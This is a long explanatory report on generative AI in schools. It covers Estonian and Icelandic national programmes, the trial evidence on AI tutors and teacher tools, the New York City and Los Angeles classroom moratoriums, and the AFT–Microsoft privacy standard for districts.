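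Later feedback was good for the teachers' tools and poor for the pupils' app. Park reports a first-year survey in which 794 of 828 teachers had used AI in their work, and 723 of them estimated that it saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. OpenAI reported a much higher figure, five hours a week, from an early survey of university staff in Slovakia, but both figures are self-reported estimates. Iti, the pupils' app, scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning it had more detractors than promoters.

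A low score doesn't prove that the app is bad for learning, because answering questions is harder work than being given an answer. Around 900 pupils tried it in autumn 2025, before the national release, and they liked the questions, according to early reports. But if pupils come to dislike the app, they will stop using it and so stop learning from it.

It is still unknown whether pupils learn anything from it. The University of Tartu is running a randomised controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and pupils' chat logs. The organisers promised findings for later in 2026, and OpenAI has promised to share them publicly, but its November report contained no measured effects on learning. In that report, OpenAI also recommends independent evaluations that a supplier can't veto, and warns governments that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction aren't evidence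 of learning. This is good advice, and the warning applies to most of the figures OpenAI published in May.

Without waiting for the trial, Estonia began extending the programme in September 2026 to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach grades 1 to 9, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Pupils in basic schools don't get Iti yet, and the programme there focuses on training their teachers. Some people consider this too hesitant. Visak told the newspaper, "We are not blind", and acknowledged that younger pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

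### Iceland keeps pupils out

Iceland tested chatbots only with teachers. In its pilot, from October 2025 to April 2026, about 300 primary and lower secondary teachers used Gemini and about 260 upper secondary and vocational teachers used Claude, according to *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education*, an article from ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions. These groups were about 5% and 14% of the teachers at their respective levels. The teachers also got training materials and a support network. *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland* (Min, 2025) described the intended uses as lesson planning, classroom materials and administrative work.

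Thordis Sigurdardottir, who runs the national directorate for schools, told Singer that pupils weren't included because they might use less of their brain power or critical thinking, which she said "is definitely not what we want".

Two teachers at a high school outside Reykjavik thought AI tools helped. Tinna Arnardottir, who teaches business, used Claude to build a game that shows pupils whether they would suit sales, marketing or management. Frida Gylfadottir used AI to turn vocabulary lists into matching games and speed challenges for her English classes, and checked them for mistakes before using them. Both worried that pupils already trusted AI too much outside school, which keeping it out of lessons would not address.

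Researchers at the University of Iceland were to study how the teachers used the chatbots, but they don't appear to have published their findings yet. Teachers of younger pupils got Gemini and teachers of older ones got Claude, so a difference in results could come from the chatbot or from the pupils' age. The study can still show which tasks teachers found worth doing with AI, which is probably what Iceland most needs to know before it decides whether to buy anything.

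### Could an American district get the same terms?

Neither country is a big customer, so their governments' bargaining power can't have come from the number of users. Miami-Dade's Gemini rollout alone covered at least five times as many pupils as AI Leap did in its first year.

Estonia and Iceland offered AI companies prestige. OpenAI's vice president for education, Leah Belsky, said Estonia was "setting an example for the world", and Anthropic described Iceland's pilot as one of the first comprehensive national ones. Few countries had signed up yet, and a company trying to win over other ministries gains a lot from being able to point to a respected school system. Both governments also kept more than one supplier. Estonia used OpenAI and Google and had negotiated with Anthropic, while Iceland split its teachers between Google and Anthropic. Google's *Transforming Nordic classrooms through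 responsible AI partnerships* notes that many Icelandic schools already used Google Classroom, which makes Iceland's decision to try Claude as well more significant.

Estonia had other advantages too. Its university could tell OpenAI in detail what a good tutor does, and the country could change its laws.

The companies conceded less than these terms suggest. Estonia insisted on a ban on training models on pupils' conversations, but OpenAI already promised all ChatGPT Edu customers that it wouldn't train on theirs. Iceland's exclusion of pupils required almost no concession from Anthropic, which doesn't let minors use Claude anyway. Estonia's real gains were the changes to the chatbot's behaviour and the local safety advice. Visak told GovInsider in spring 2026 that he was still pushing the companies on safety for under-18s.

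A large American district could probably get much of this. It could hire a nearby university to write criteria for a good tutor, ask several companies to build a chatbot that meets them, and keep it from pupils until it does. It could also afford the work, since Los Angeles spent $3 million on its failed chatbot from AllHere, not far below the whole budget for AI Leap's pilot year. But a district can't pass a law that makes pupils' chats private, and parents would still have the right to see them under FERPA. It also offers a company less prestige, because the company can choose from thousands of other districts.

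A small district on its own would have to take the standard product. It could negotiate a better deal by joining with other districts, as districts already do for privacy agreements, or by leaving the negotiation to its state, which can change the law and has public universities. The results might still disappoint. Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu discusses why other countries may find Estonia's approach hard to copy in the Education Technology Society podcast episode *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*

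Iceland's approach is much easier to copy. A district of any size can give some of its teachers a chatbot for six months, withhold it from pupils and ask a university to study the results before signing a longer agreement.

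## What is known about the effects on teaching and learning

American schools are adopting AI faster than researchers can study it. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 54% of middle and high school students said they used AI for school, and 53% of English, maths and science teachers used it for teaching tasks.

Existing research covers several different outcomes, and people can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another. A teacher can enjoy a workshop without changing how she teaches, or save an hour by using a chatbot while her pupils learn no more than before, or less.

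### Whether training changes teaching

Half of teachers had had some AI training by autumn 2025, according to the EdWeek surveys that Langreo cited, but the surveys counted anyone who had attended even one session, which could be an hour after school. In an NPR/Ipsos poll, more than half of teachers said their school hadn't given them guidance on how to handle AI (Walker, 2026, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*).

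OpenAI surveyed the more than 1,600 educators at its AI Skills Jams and received 802 responses. Of these, 92% said they left with a tool they could use again, and 29% wanted more practice. About half the participants evidently didn't respond, and people who liked a workshop are probably more willing to fill in a form about it. If none of the others left with a useful tool, the true share would be:

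0.92 × 802 ÷ 1,600 = about 46%

The real figure is probably well above that, but even 100% would only show what teachers thought at the end of the workshop day. The Fairfax music teacher who made a planning guide for the year may use it every week or never open it again, and the survey wouldn't show which. The survey also has no comparison group. Teachers who give up part of their summer for an AI workshop are likely to be keen on AI already, and might have started using it without the workshop.

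A better test would be fairly simple. If 200 teachers signed up, the organiser could pick 100 at random to attend in June and have the other 100 attend in January, so everyone would still get the training. In the autumn, researchers could compare the two groups' lessons, working hours and pupils' test results.

No one seems to have tested a company's AI course for teachers in this way. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, found 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect, and none of them tested a course that trains teachers to use AI. The closest is a trial in which 369 American maths and science teachers got automated feedback on their lessons for five months. They asked 20% more questions that probe pupils' thinking, but the researchers couldn't detect any change in how much pupils talked or reasoned.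 So even when a programme changes what teachers do, pupils may not benefit.

### How much time teachers save

The best evidence on whether AI saves teachers time comes from a trial in England. Palak Roy and colleagues (2024) studied 259 science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds in 68 schools. For 10 weeks, one group could use ChatGPT to prepare lessons, with a guide to using it, and the other prepared without AI. Walker and colleagues report that the ChatGPT group saved an average of 25 minutes a week, or 31% of their preparation time, with no detected loss of quality in the lesson plans. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, funded the trial together with a foundation set up by Hg, a firm that invests in software companies.

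Saving 25 minutes a week adds up to about 16 hours over a 38-week school year, which is worthwhile. But Estonian teachers estimated that they saved much more, 1.8 hours a week, across all their work.

Universities have tested AI for marking. In one American economics course, teaching assistants who got AI suggestions wrote nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. Their students improved their essays more but didn't do significantly better on a later test. The trial had only 11 teaching assistants, so it's weak evidence of what would happen in a high school.

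AI tools that save teachers time can also make pupils less interested in their classes. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports an experiment in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Some of the 193 teachers received a ChatGPT-based assistant built around the national curriculum, and the others taught as usual. Most teachers with the assistant used it to produce lecture notes, syllabuses and exercises. After about 10 weeks, their pupils found the classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. The pupils' interest in the subject for its own sake (intrinsic motivation) fell by 0.11 standard deviations.

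A standard deviation measures how spread out a group's results are, and researchers use it to compare studies that used different tests. A fall of 0.11 standard deviations is modest and would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the experiment.

Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it with few changes. He can't confirm this, because his team didn't watch any lessons or analyse the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, so the study didn't compare using AI with using none. Sungu told the reporter that in his own university teaching, he spends as much time fixing AI output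 as it saves him.

An American trial of Tutor CoPilot found the opposite pattern. The tool gives human tutors suggestions, such as a question to ask next, while they work with a child. In the trial, which involved 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, it raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by about 4 percentage points, and the gains were largest for pupils of the weaker and less experienced tutors. Nobody has directly tested why the two tools had such different effects.

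### Practice marks and exam marks

Most of the research is about students. Of the 52 studies in the Stanford review, 42 tested tools that students use themselves, and many of those took place in colleges. The review includes five new studies in American K-12 settings, while the previous review, in March, had none. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI looks more promising when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently.

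The best-known warning comes from another Turkish experiment, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), in which about 1,000 high school pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions over a semester. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints and withheld answers, and some without AI. Practice results rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the tutor version, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*.

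The pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The tutor version avoided most of this harm. Its users' practice results had more than doubled, but they did no better in the exam than pupils who had worked without AI, so the practice results were a poor measure of how much they had learned.

Data from ALEKS, an American maths platform, show a similar pattern. Researchers compared word problems, which a pupil can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the word problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The study wasn't randomised, but comparing two kinds of problem on the same platform rules out many other explanations,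 such as a general decline in maths after the pandemic.

The reported gap was even bigger in a Chinese study that tracked 26,811 secondary pupils over 30 months. It found that AI raised homework scores by 18% while closed-book exam scores fell by 20%, according to PPC Land. The study is a working paper that followed pupils' behaviour over time, so it deserves less weight than the randomised trials.

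### Note-taking against a chatbot

Microsoft researchers helped run one of the trials with results least favourable to AI. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools. Each pupil studied two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. All the pupils used a chatbot for one passage. For the other, about half only took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, they all sat an unannounced test.

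The 344 pupils in the final analysis remembered and understood more of a passage when they took notes on it than when they studied it with the chatbot. They scored 10.8 out of 20 for recalling facts after taking notes, against 8.8 after using the chatbot, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. On comprehension they scored 4.9 out of 12 against 4.0. Using both methods had a much smaller advantage over using the chatbot alone, perhaps because many pupils pasted the chatbot's answers into their notes. For about a quarter of them, more than 70% of the notes overlapped with the chatbot's output.

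The pupils could ask the chatbot anything. Singer told Fresh Air that they had it summarise the reading, but only 588 of their 4,929 prompts asked for a summary. Almost half asked for background or a fuller explanation, and many of these were good questions, such as why America was afraid of communism. The test covered only the passages, so pupils got no credit for anything else they had learned.

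The trial found that using a chatbot was worse than taking notes, which is a demanding comparison. It had no group that only read the text, so it can't show whether using the chatbot was better or worse than just reading. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

Pupils misjudged which method helped them learn more. In the group that tried both, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred taking notes, and on average they rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning. This is another reason to be careful with satisfaction surveys.

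Singer also described a study in which researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 adults who used AI in their jobs how much critical thinking they had done on particular tasks. People with more trust in the AI reported less critical thinking. Singer said the study had found that handing work to chatbots hindered people's critical thinking, but it can't support that conclusion. The researchers didn't test how well people could think, and people may have trusted the AI with easier tasks. The study is also weak evidence about children, because it relied on working adults' reports about themselves.

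### When AI tutors help

The strongest result in favour of AI comes from the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their seventh- and eighth-grade maths lessons. Pupils worked in pairs on goals the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Their maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with those of pupils who had ordinary lessons. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, a large gain for eight weeks.

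Walker and colleagues report a sample of 1,423 pupils, fewer than the 1,763 Google mentioned, presumably because some missed a test. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The result reflects everything the programme included, such as working in pairs towards clear goals, which might have helped without Gemini.

Google's other main trial involved 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When a pupil got stuck on an online maths exercise, a tutor started a text chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others Google's LearnLM model drafted them and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed, and pupils did at least as well with the checked drafts as with human tutors alone, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the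 maths platform Eedi. This is encouraging, but most schools that use a chatbot don't have an expert check every message before a pupil sees it.

### What happened in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial much closer to ordinary school use, run over two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades whose struggling pupils would use Khan Academy's maths exercises during their daily remedial sessions. These pupils also had Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Pupils in the other grades had their usual mix of small-group teaching and other maths software.

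Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. For a pupil who took part actively for the whole second year, the estimate is 0.14. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasised the higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That figure is reasonable for a pupil who stays in the programme. But neither estimate measures what the AI tutor, Khanmigo, added, because pupils got it together with the exercises. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without the tutor imply about the same gain per hour of practice.

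The chat records suggest this was because pupils made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96% of pupils tried it at least once, the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were a word or two, or a click on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a maths question or a step of reasoning.

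The problem, Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, is that most students don't use Khanmigo as a tutor. In a Stanford study of another AI tutor, pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, so it may still be good value. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of around 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars. A district that can't afford tutors might sensibly buy the exercises, but it shouldn't assume that the chatbot is what makes them effective.

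A second experiment in the same district tested the effect of the chatbot alone. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave more than 6,000 pupils the same maths software, but only some of them had an AI tutor. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, there was no clear overall gain. The best result was among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. In that group, pupils with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on one kind of question they had practised, but the difference was only marginally significant.

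### Who paid for the studies

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Main result | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, England | 259 teachers | Planning without AI | 25 minutes a week saved | Education Endowment Foundation and Hg Foundation |
| Sungu and colleagues, Turkey | 193 teachers, 2,816 pupils | Usual teaching | Motivation down 0.11 standard deviations, average scores unchanged | University of Pennsylvania researchers; funder not given |
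| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | About 1,000 pupils | Practice without AI | Exam scores down 17% with an ordinary chatbot | University-led; funder not given |
| Kreijkes and colleagues, England | 344 pupils | Note-taking | Notes better by 0.44 standard deviations for retention | Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft staff; no specific grant |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils | Ordinary lessons | Maths up 0.258 standard deviations | Google and Fab AI |
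| Google and Eedi, Britain | 165 pupils | Human tutors | At least as good | Google and Eedi |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Struggling pupils in 18 schools | Usual remedial maths | Up 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, Tennessee | More than 6,000 pupils | Same software without AI | No clear overall gain | The same four funders |

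Google's trials produced results favorable to the company. So did a small trial of Learn Your Way, Google's AI version of a textbook, in which 58 American high school students remembered more than those who read an ordinary digital textbook. The trials with independent funding found smaller benefits, or none from the AI itself. The note-taking paper reported a result unfavorable to chatbots, even though eight of the 12 people who wrote it worked for Microsoft.

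The studies also differ in what they tested. Google tested AI for seven or eight weeks with a teacher or tutor closely involved, while Oreopoulos and Low observed two years of routine use. Those designs would probably produce different results regardless of who funded them, and eight studies are too few to separate any effect of funding from the effect of design.

Selective publication, in which a company runs several trials and publishes only the ones it likes, is harder to detect. Registering a trial publicly before it starts makes this more difficult, and both Tennessee trials and the note-taking trial were on public registers. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which covers a set of small trials of Medly, an AI tutor for British science exams, thanks the company "for the opportunity to publish the results". This suggests that the company may have had some say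 over publication. The paper reports better short-term exam answers from pupils who used the tutor, but warns that some pupils dropped out and that other researchers should repeat the work.

No study yet shows whether gains from AI last. In the new American research that found a benefit, the longest follow-ups came about a week after the lesson. Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft accepts that AI can hold pupils back when schools use it casually and without a teacher's oversight, Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*.

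### What earlier campaigns delivered

Schools have had maths software for decades, and it has usually helped a little. Field experiments generally find gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, as Oreopoulos and Low explain, so the Tennessee result is typical. The usual problem is that pupils don't use the software much. The median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year, and the most impressive results often come from a small minority of keen users.

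The coding campaign of the 2010s got more pupils to study computer science, and more chose it at university, but Singer told Fresh Air that computer science graduates are now struggling to find jobs.

One Laptop per Child, the programme that UNICEF's Steven Vosloo compared with the rush for AI, has been tested much more thoroughly. Peru bought hundreds of thousands of its cheap laptops, and economists working with the Inter-American Development Bank, a public lender, compared rural primary schools that got them with similar schools chosen at random to go without. Julián Cristia and colleagues published the first results in 2012, from 319 schools after 15 months. Computers per pupil had risen from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them a lot more at school and at home. Their maths and language scores hadn't improved, but they did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning.

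Santiago Cueto and colleagues later followed 531 schools, using official records up to 2016. They found no significant effect on pupils' academic performance or on whether they finished secondary school or went to university. They also found some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved through the grades more slowly. The children had become better at using computers, but the early gains in reasoning didn't show up in the later data.

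AI may well do better than the laptops in Peru's schools did, because a chatbot can respond to a child's mistake. Peru also gave its teachers some training, but the training didn't improve their digital skills, and they made little use of the laptops in class.

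## District bans and the privacy standard that followed

On 2 September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, stopped most of their pupils from using generative AI at school. Together, the decisions affect nearly a million children. A week later, the AFT and Microsoft announced a privacy standard that any American district can add to its Microsoft contract.

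### New York City

For the 2026-27 school year, the city's moratorium covers pupils from 2-K, its preschool programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. That is nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The moratorium applies to any software that lets pupils use generative AI, so it covers reading tutors as well as chatbots.

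According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the moratorium applies only through eighth grade, but older students may use generative AI only for purposes the district has approved. A high school student who isn't in a pilot or a career course therefore can't use it in class, although the district doesn't call this a moratorium. Other accounts describe the high school rules differently. Chalkbeat wrote that high schools could use AI in limited ways, while Sparks described a ban that also covered "most high schools".

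| Grades | Pupils' use of generative AI | Individual screen time in class |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | None | None |
| 3 to 5 | None | 30 minutes a day recommended as a maximum |
| 6 to 8 | None | 45 minutes a day recommended as a maximum |
| 9 to 12 | Approved purposes only | No limit |

The district has approved five pilots for high schools, capped at 50,000 students, or roughly 17% of high schoolers. Each school can run them in at most five classes, and no student can join more than one. Edia, for example, coaches students through maths problems for 20 minutes a week and never for homework. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that none of the five is a chatbot and that the pilots wouldn't bring ChatGPT or Claude into the curriculum (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

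Every high school student must also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and its risks. That is far less than the full course that Code.org is campaigning for states to require.

Pupils with disabilities can still use the assistive technology in their individual plans, and pupils learning English can still use the tools they need. Chalkbeat's examples are eye-tracking technology that helps children with cerebral palsy type and an app that helps English learners communicate with their teachers.

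Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. They may not use AI for marking, monitoring behaviour or decisions about a pupil's placement or promotion. The district also requires qualified professionals to develop all special education documents, and Chalkbeat reports that teachers can't use AI for special education plans. That would presumably rule out the agents Yasheema Cook was building at the academy's March session to help write her pupils' plans.

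#### Turning the AI off

The city will have trouble enforcing the policy. Officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, and they announced no clear way to check that schools comply with the policy. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, worried that individual schools and teachers would have to work out after the fact whether their software complied with it.

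The city has more control over its suppliers. It is disabling AI features in 38 programs it already has under contract and will drop any product whose maker can't turn them off. The 38 include Amira, a reading tutor in 222 schools, and Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's digital reading curriculum, though the company told Chalkbeat that the curriculum had no student-facing AI in the first place. If the city and a major supplier disagree about whether a product contains AI, principals are unlikely to find it easier to tell. Campaigners said officials had told them the city would also remove Gemini, which is on many pupils' Chromebooks.

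Mamdani defended the policy by saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. This is close to right. The independently funded trial in Tennessee's middle schools found better maths scores but couldn't show that the AI tutor caused them. The moratorium also means that New York won't produce its own evidence about younger pupils this year, since all its pilots are in high schools.

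In April 2027, a new Technology in Schools Coalition of teachers, parents, students, officials and experts will recommend what to do next. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, said she would serve on the coalition. She has already recommended giving high school students more than an hour a week with AI tools.

### Los Angeles and other districts

Los Angeles went further than New York. Its moratorium covers all of its estimated 378,000 pupils (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026, *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*). It lasts for the 2026-27 school year while the district reviews its policy (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

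The district uses software to block generative AI on pupils' school laptops and tablets, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). The block is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on every teacher, but it doesn't cover pupils' own phones. The moratorium applies to pupils, so teachers can presumably still use AI, though the district is reviewing their use too.

The announcement surprised parents and even the school board. Only the day before, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) had explained how readers could help the district decide. Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT, allowed it again, then launched its own chatbot and shut that down, so teachers had some reason to doubt that the latest policy would last. *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (EdSource, 2026) reported mixed reactions from students and education experts.

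Most large districts haven't followed. Just before the two announcements, Chris Mills Rodrigo looked at about 25 of the biggest and found that most were cautious. They had rules against particular uses but were unclear about when pupils could use a chatbot. A few smaller systems had set age limits. Katy, outside Houston, restricts generative AI through sixth grade, and Haddonfield, in New Jersey, bars AI through second grade. Walker reported that school board candidates in Chicago have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

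### The parents who asked for a ban

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three, leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, one of the groups behind New York's decision. She became alarmed when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that his class was replacing physical books with reading assessments that used AI, Keierleber reported. In 2025 she joined other parents in demanding a moratorium.

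City councillor Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints that year from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program. He said the school's parents, teachers and principal hadn't wanted it, but a small faction in the education department had pushed for it.

The campaign was also national. In April 2026, more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called for a moratorium on AI in schools, according to Fortune (2026). Nicki Petrossi, co-founder of the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Walker that one parent called today's children "the guinea pig generation". She also said that a school was asking another parent's five-year-old, who still believed in the Tooth Fairy, to interact with chatbots.

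These parents make two arguments. One is that schools are trying out a product on children before anyone knows whether it helps them learn, a question that better research could eventually answer. The other is that a five-year-old may be too young to understand that a chatbot isn't a person, and neither a better product nor a promise about data would change this.

A coalition of New York advocates had asked for two years and got one. Clancy told Education Week that the screen limits after second grade were "only easily ignored recommendations", and that the pilots would make high school students guinea pigs for big technology companies. The limits are recommendations, as she says, but the pilots are small and nobody has to use one for more than about 45 minutes a week.

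### What the bans take away

Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools who now runs an education programme at the Aspen Institute, thinks sweeping bans could deprive schools of useful tools. She told Walker that technology lets teachers add to their lessons, which has many benefits for pupils who have special needs or are learning English, and that "we shouldn't throw that out".

New York's exceptions cover much of this. Its teachers can also use a chatbot themselves, for example to translate a passage. But a middle school pupil who is stuck on a word while the teacher is busy can't ask a general chatbot to explain it in Spanish. Much will depend on how generously schools interpret the promise of "necessary" tools, and a cautious principal may well refuse anything that isn't in a pupil's formal plan.

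Richard Buery, who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity in New York, objected to a "blanket" ban "without exceptions". His examples were AI-made lessons for parents to use at home and faster feedback on pupils' work. The policy does have exceptions, and teachers can still use AI to make those lessons. But it does rule out the faster feedback in the lower grades, because pupils can't get feedback from an AI tool and teachers can't use one for marking.

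### What Microsoft agreed to

The AFT had been negotiating with Microsoft for months before the two cities acted, so the bans didn't cause the privacy standard, though they may have sped it up. Brad Smith signed it for Microsoft and Randi Weingarten for the union on 7 September, and they announced it two days later. The full text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), is 31 pages long and contains ten principles.

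| Subject | What Microsoft must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Keep student and educator data out of AI training, even with names removed | Microsoft may use some data for safety tools, for example to detect a risk of self-harm |
| Usage data | De-identify technical records of how people use its products | Microsoft may then use them to fix and improve the products |
| Companion chatbots | Offer no features that simulate friendship or foster emotional dependency | Covers educational products only |
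| Data breaches | Tell the district within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach | The first notice can be incomplete |
| Audits | Hold or pursue outside security and privacy certifications | Microsoft doesn't expect its AI management certificate until the end of 2027 |
| Remedies | Fix violations, or face cancellation and claims for damages | A district's rights depend on its own contract |

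The rules for training data differ from those for usage data. If a pupil asks Microsoft's AI to check an essay, the company can't train a model on the essay, even after removing her name. But if thousands of pupils close the essay checker after ten seconds, Microsoft can count them and use the counts to redesign it, though not for advertising or to build a profile of any pupil.

The ban on companion chatbots also forbids features designed to keep pupils engaged for longer than a task requires or to encourage them to disclose sensitive information. The word "designed" could limit the ban's reach, because a pupil can become attached to a homework helper that nobody built to encourage attachment.

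The audits are mostly certificates from outside firms. To check the training ban, the academy relies largely on a written statement from a senior Microsoft officer, which the company must provide once a year on request. Microsoft must also keep records of what it does under the safety exception and make them available for review.

The AFT announced that "students can never be tracked", but the agreement allows behavioural tracking if a district approves it in writing. The agreement's list of prohibited practices also does not apply to two Microsoft tools that coach pupils in public speaking.

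#### Which products it covers

The agreement applies to AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It expressly excludes general-purpose software for office work, search and communication, even when schools use it. This could be a large gap, because much of what schools get from Microsoft is the same software offices use. A district that has given its staff Copilot, as Broward County has, would need to know whether its version counts as an educational product. The published agreement leaves the space for product names blank, so a district should ask Microsoft for a list before relying on the standard.

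### How the standard binds Microsoft

The standard works through two contracts. The first is the two-year agreement between Microsoft and the academy, which Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. The second is a contract rider, a set of extra terms that a school district adds to its own agreement with Microsoft.

The agreement says the principles apply to customers that have "opted in". Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, explains that since 1 November districts can add the protections to new or existing contracts. They don't have to renegotiate or wait for a renewal, as K-12 Dive also reported, but districts that don't ask for the protections keep their old terms. Sparks's report that the standard would apply to existing Microsoft contracts from 1 November is therefore not quite right.

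Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had expressed interest by early December. The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts, so even if all of them sign, they will make up about 0.2%. Only a month had passed, and large districts would count for more than small ones. But adding the terms requires little of a district, so the slow start probably means that many don't know they can.

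#### What happens if Microsoft breaks the rules

If Microsoft breaks the added terms and doesn't fix the problem, the district can cancel its contract and seek damages. The standard sets no fixed penalty, so the district would normally have to prove its losses. That is fairly simple after a data breach, when the district has to pay for lawyers and letters to parents. It would be much harder if Microsoft trained a model on pupils' essays, because the district might struggle to put a price on the harm.

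The academy can remove Microsoft from the standard and announce the removal, but only after consulting the company and giving it a reasonable time to fix the problem. It can't remove Microsoft merely because the fix is taking a long time. In an emergency, the academy or a district can ask a court to stop the harm immediately.

Districts that haven't added the terms have good reason to do so soon, because they could lose the chance if Microsoft left the agreement with the academy. Districts that have already added them would presumably keep them.

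### Why a contract and not a law

Weingarten justified the agreement by saying that FERPA and HIPAA, the federal laws on student and medical records, "never envisioned the advent of AI". Spelhaug similarly told Keierleber that companies needed to do more until lawmakers wrote rules. State bills may eventually provide some rules.

FERPA's lack of enforcement is a better reason for a contract than the law's age. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that the government has never enforced the law. Families can't enforce it in court either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals can't sue under FERPA.

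If a software company exposes pupils' records, their parents can complain under FERPA to the federal Education Department, but the department's most serious penalty would take money from the school, not the company. The rider lets the district cancel its contract with the company and sue. Parents can't sue under the rider, so they depend on the district, which may be reluctant to lose software its teachers use every day.

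### The objections to the standard

Clancy called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it didn't adequately address parents' concerns about learning and well-being. She is largely right about learning, because a product could meet all ten principles without teaching pupils anything. The agreement requires Microsoft to pay for an independent study within a year, but the study will examine whether the products work equally well for different groups of pupils, and equal results would not show that the products work well.

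Her criticism is less fair on well-being. The standard restricts companion chatbots and requires Microsoft to evaluate its safeguards for topics such as suicide and abuse. It also lets districts turn products off by grade and age. Spelhaug said the standard was a chance to "raise the bar and address some of the concerns", and that innovation should never come at the expense of learning or a child's well-being.

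The unions don't treat the standard as a substitute for the bans. Weingarten said she supported the moratoriums in both cities. Mulgrew wants teachers with AI training to examine the materials before New York considers lifting its moratorium.

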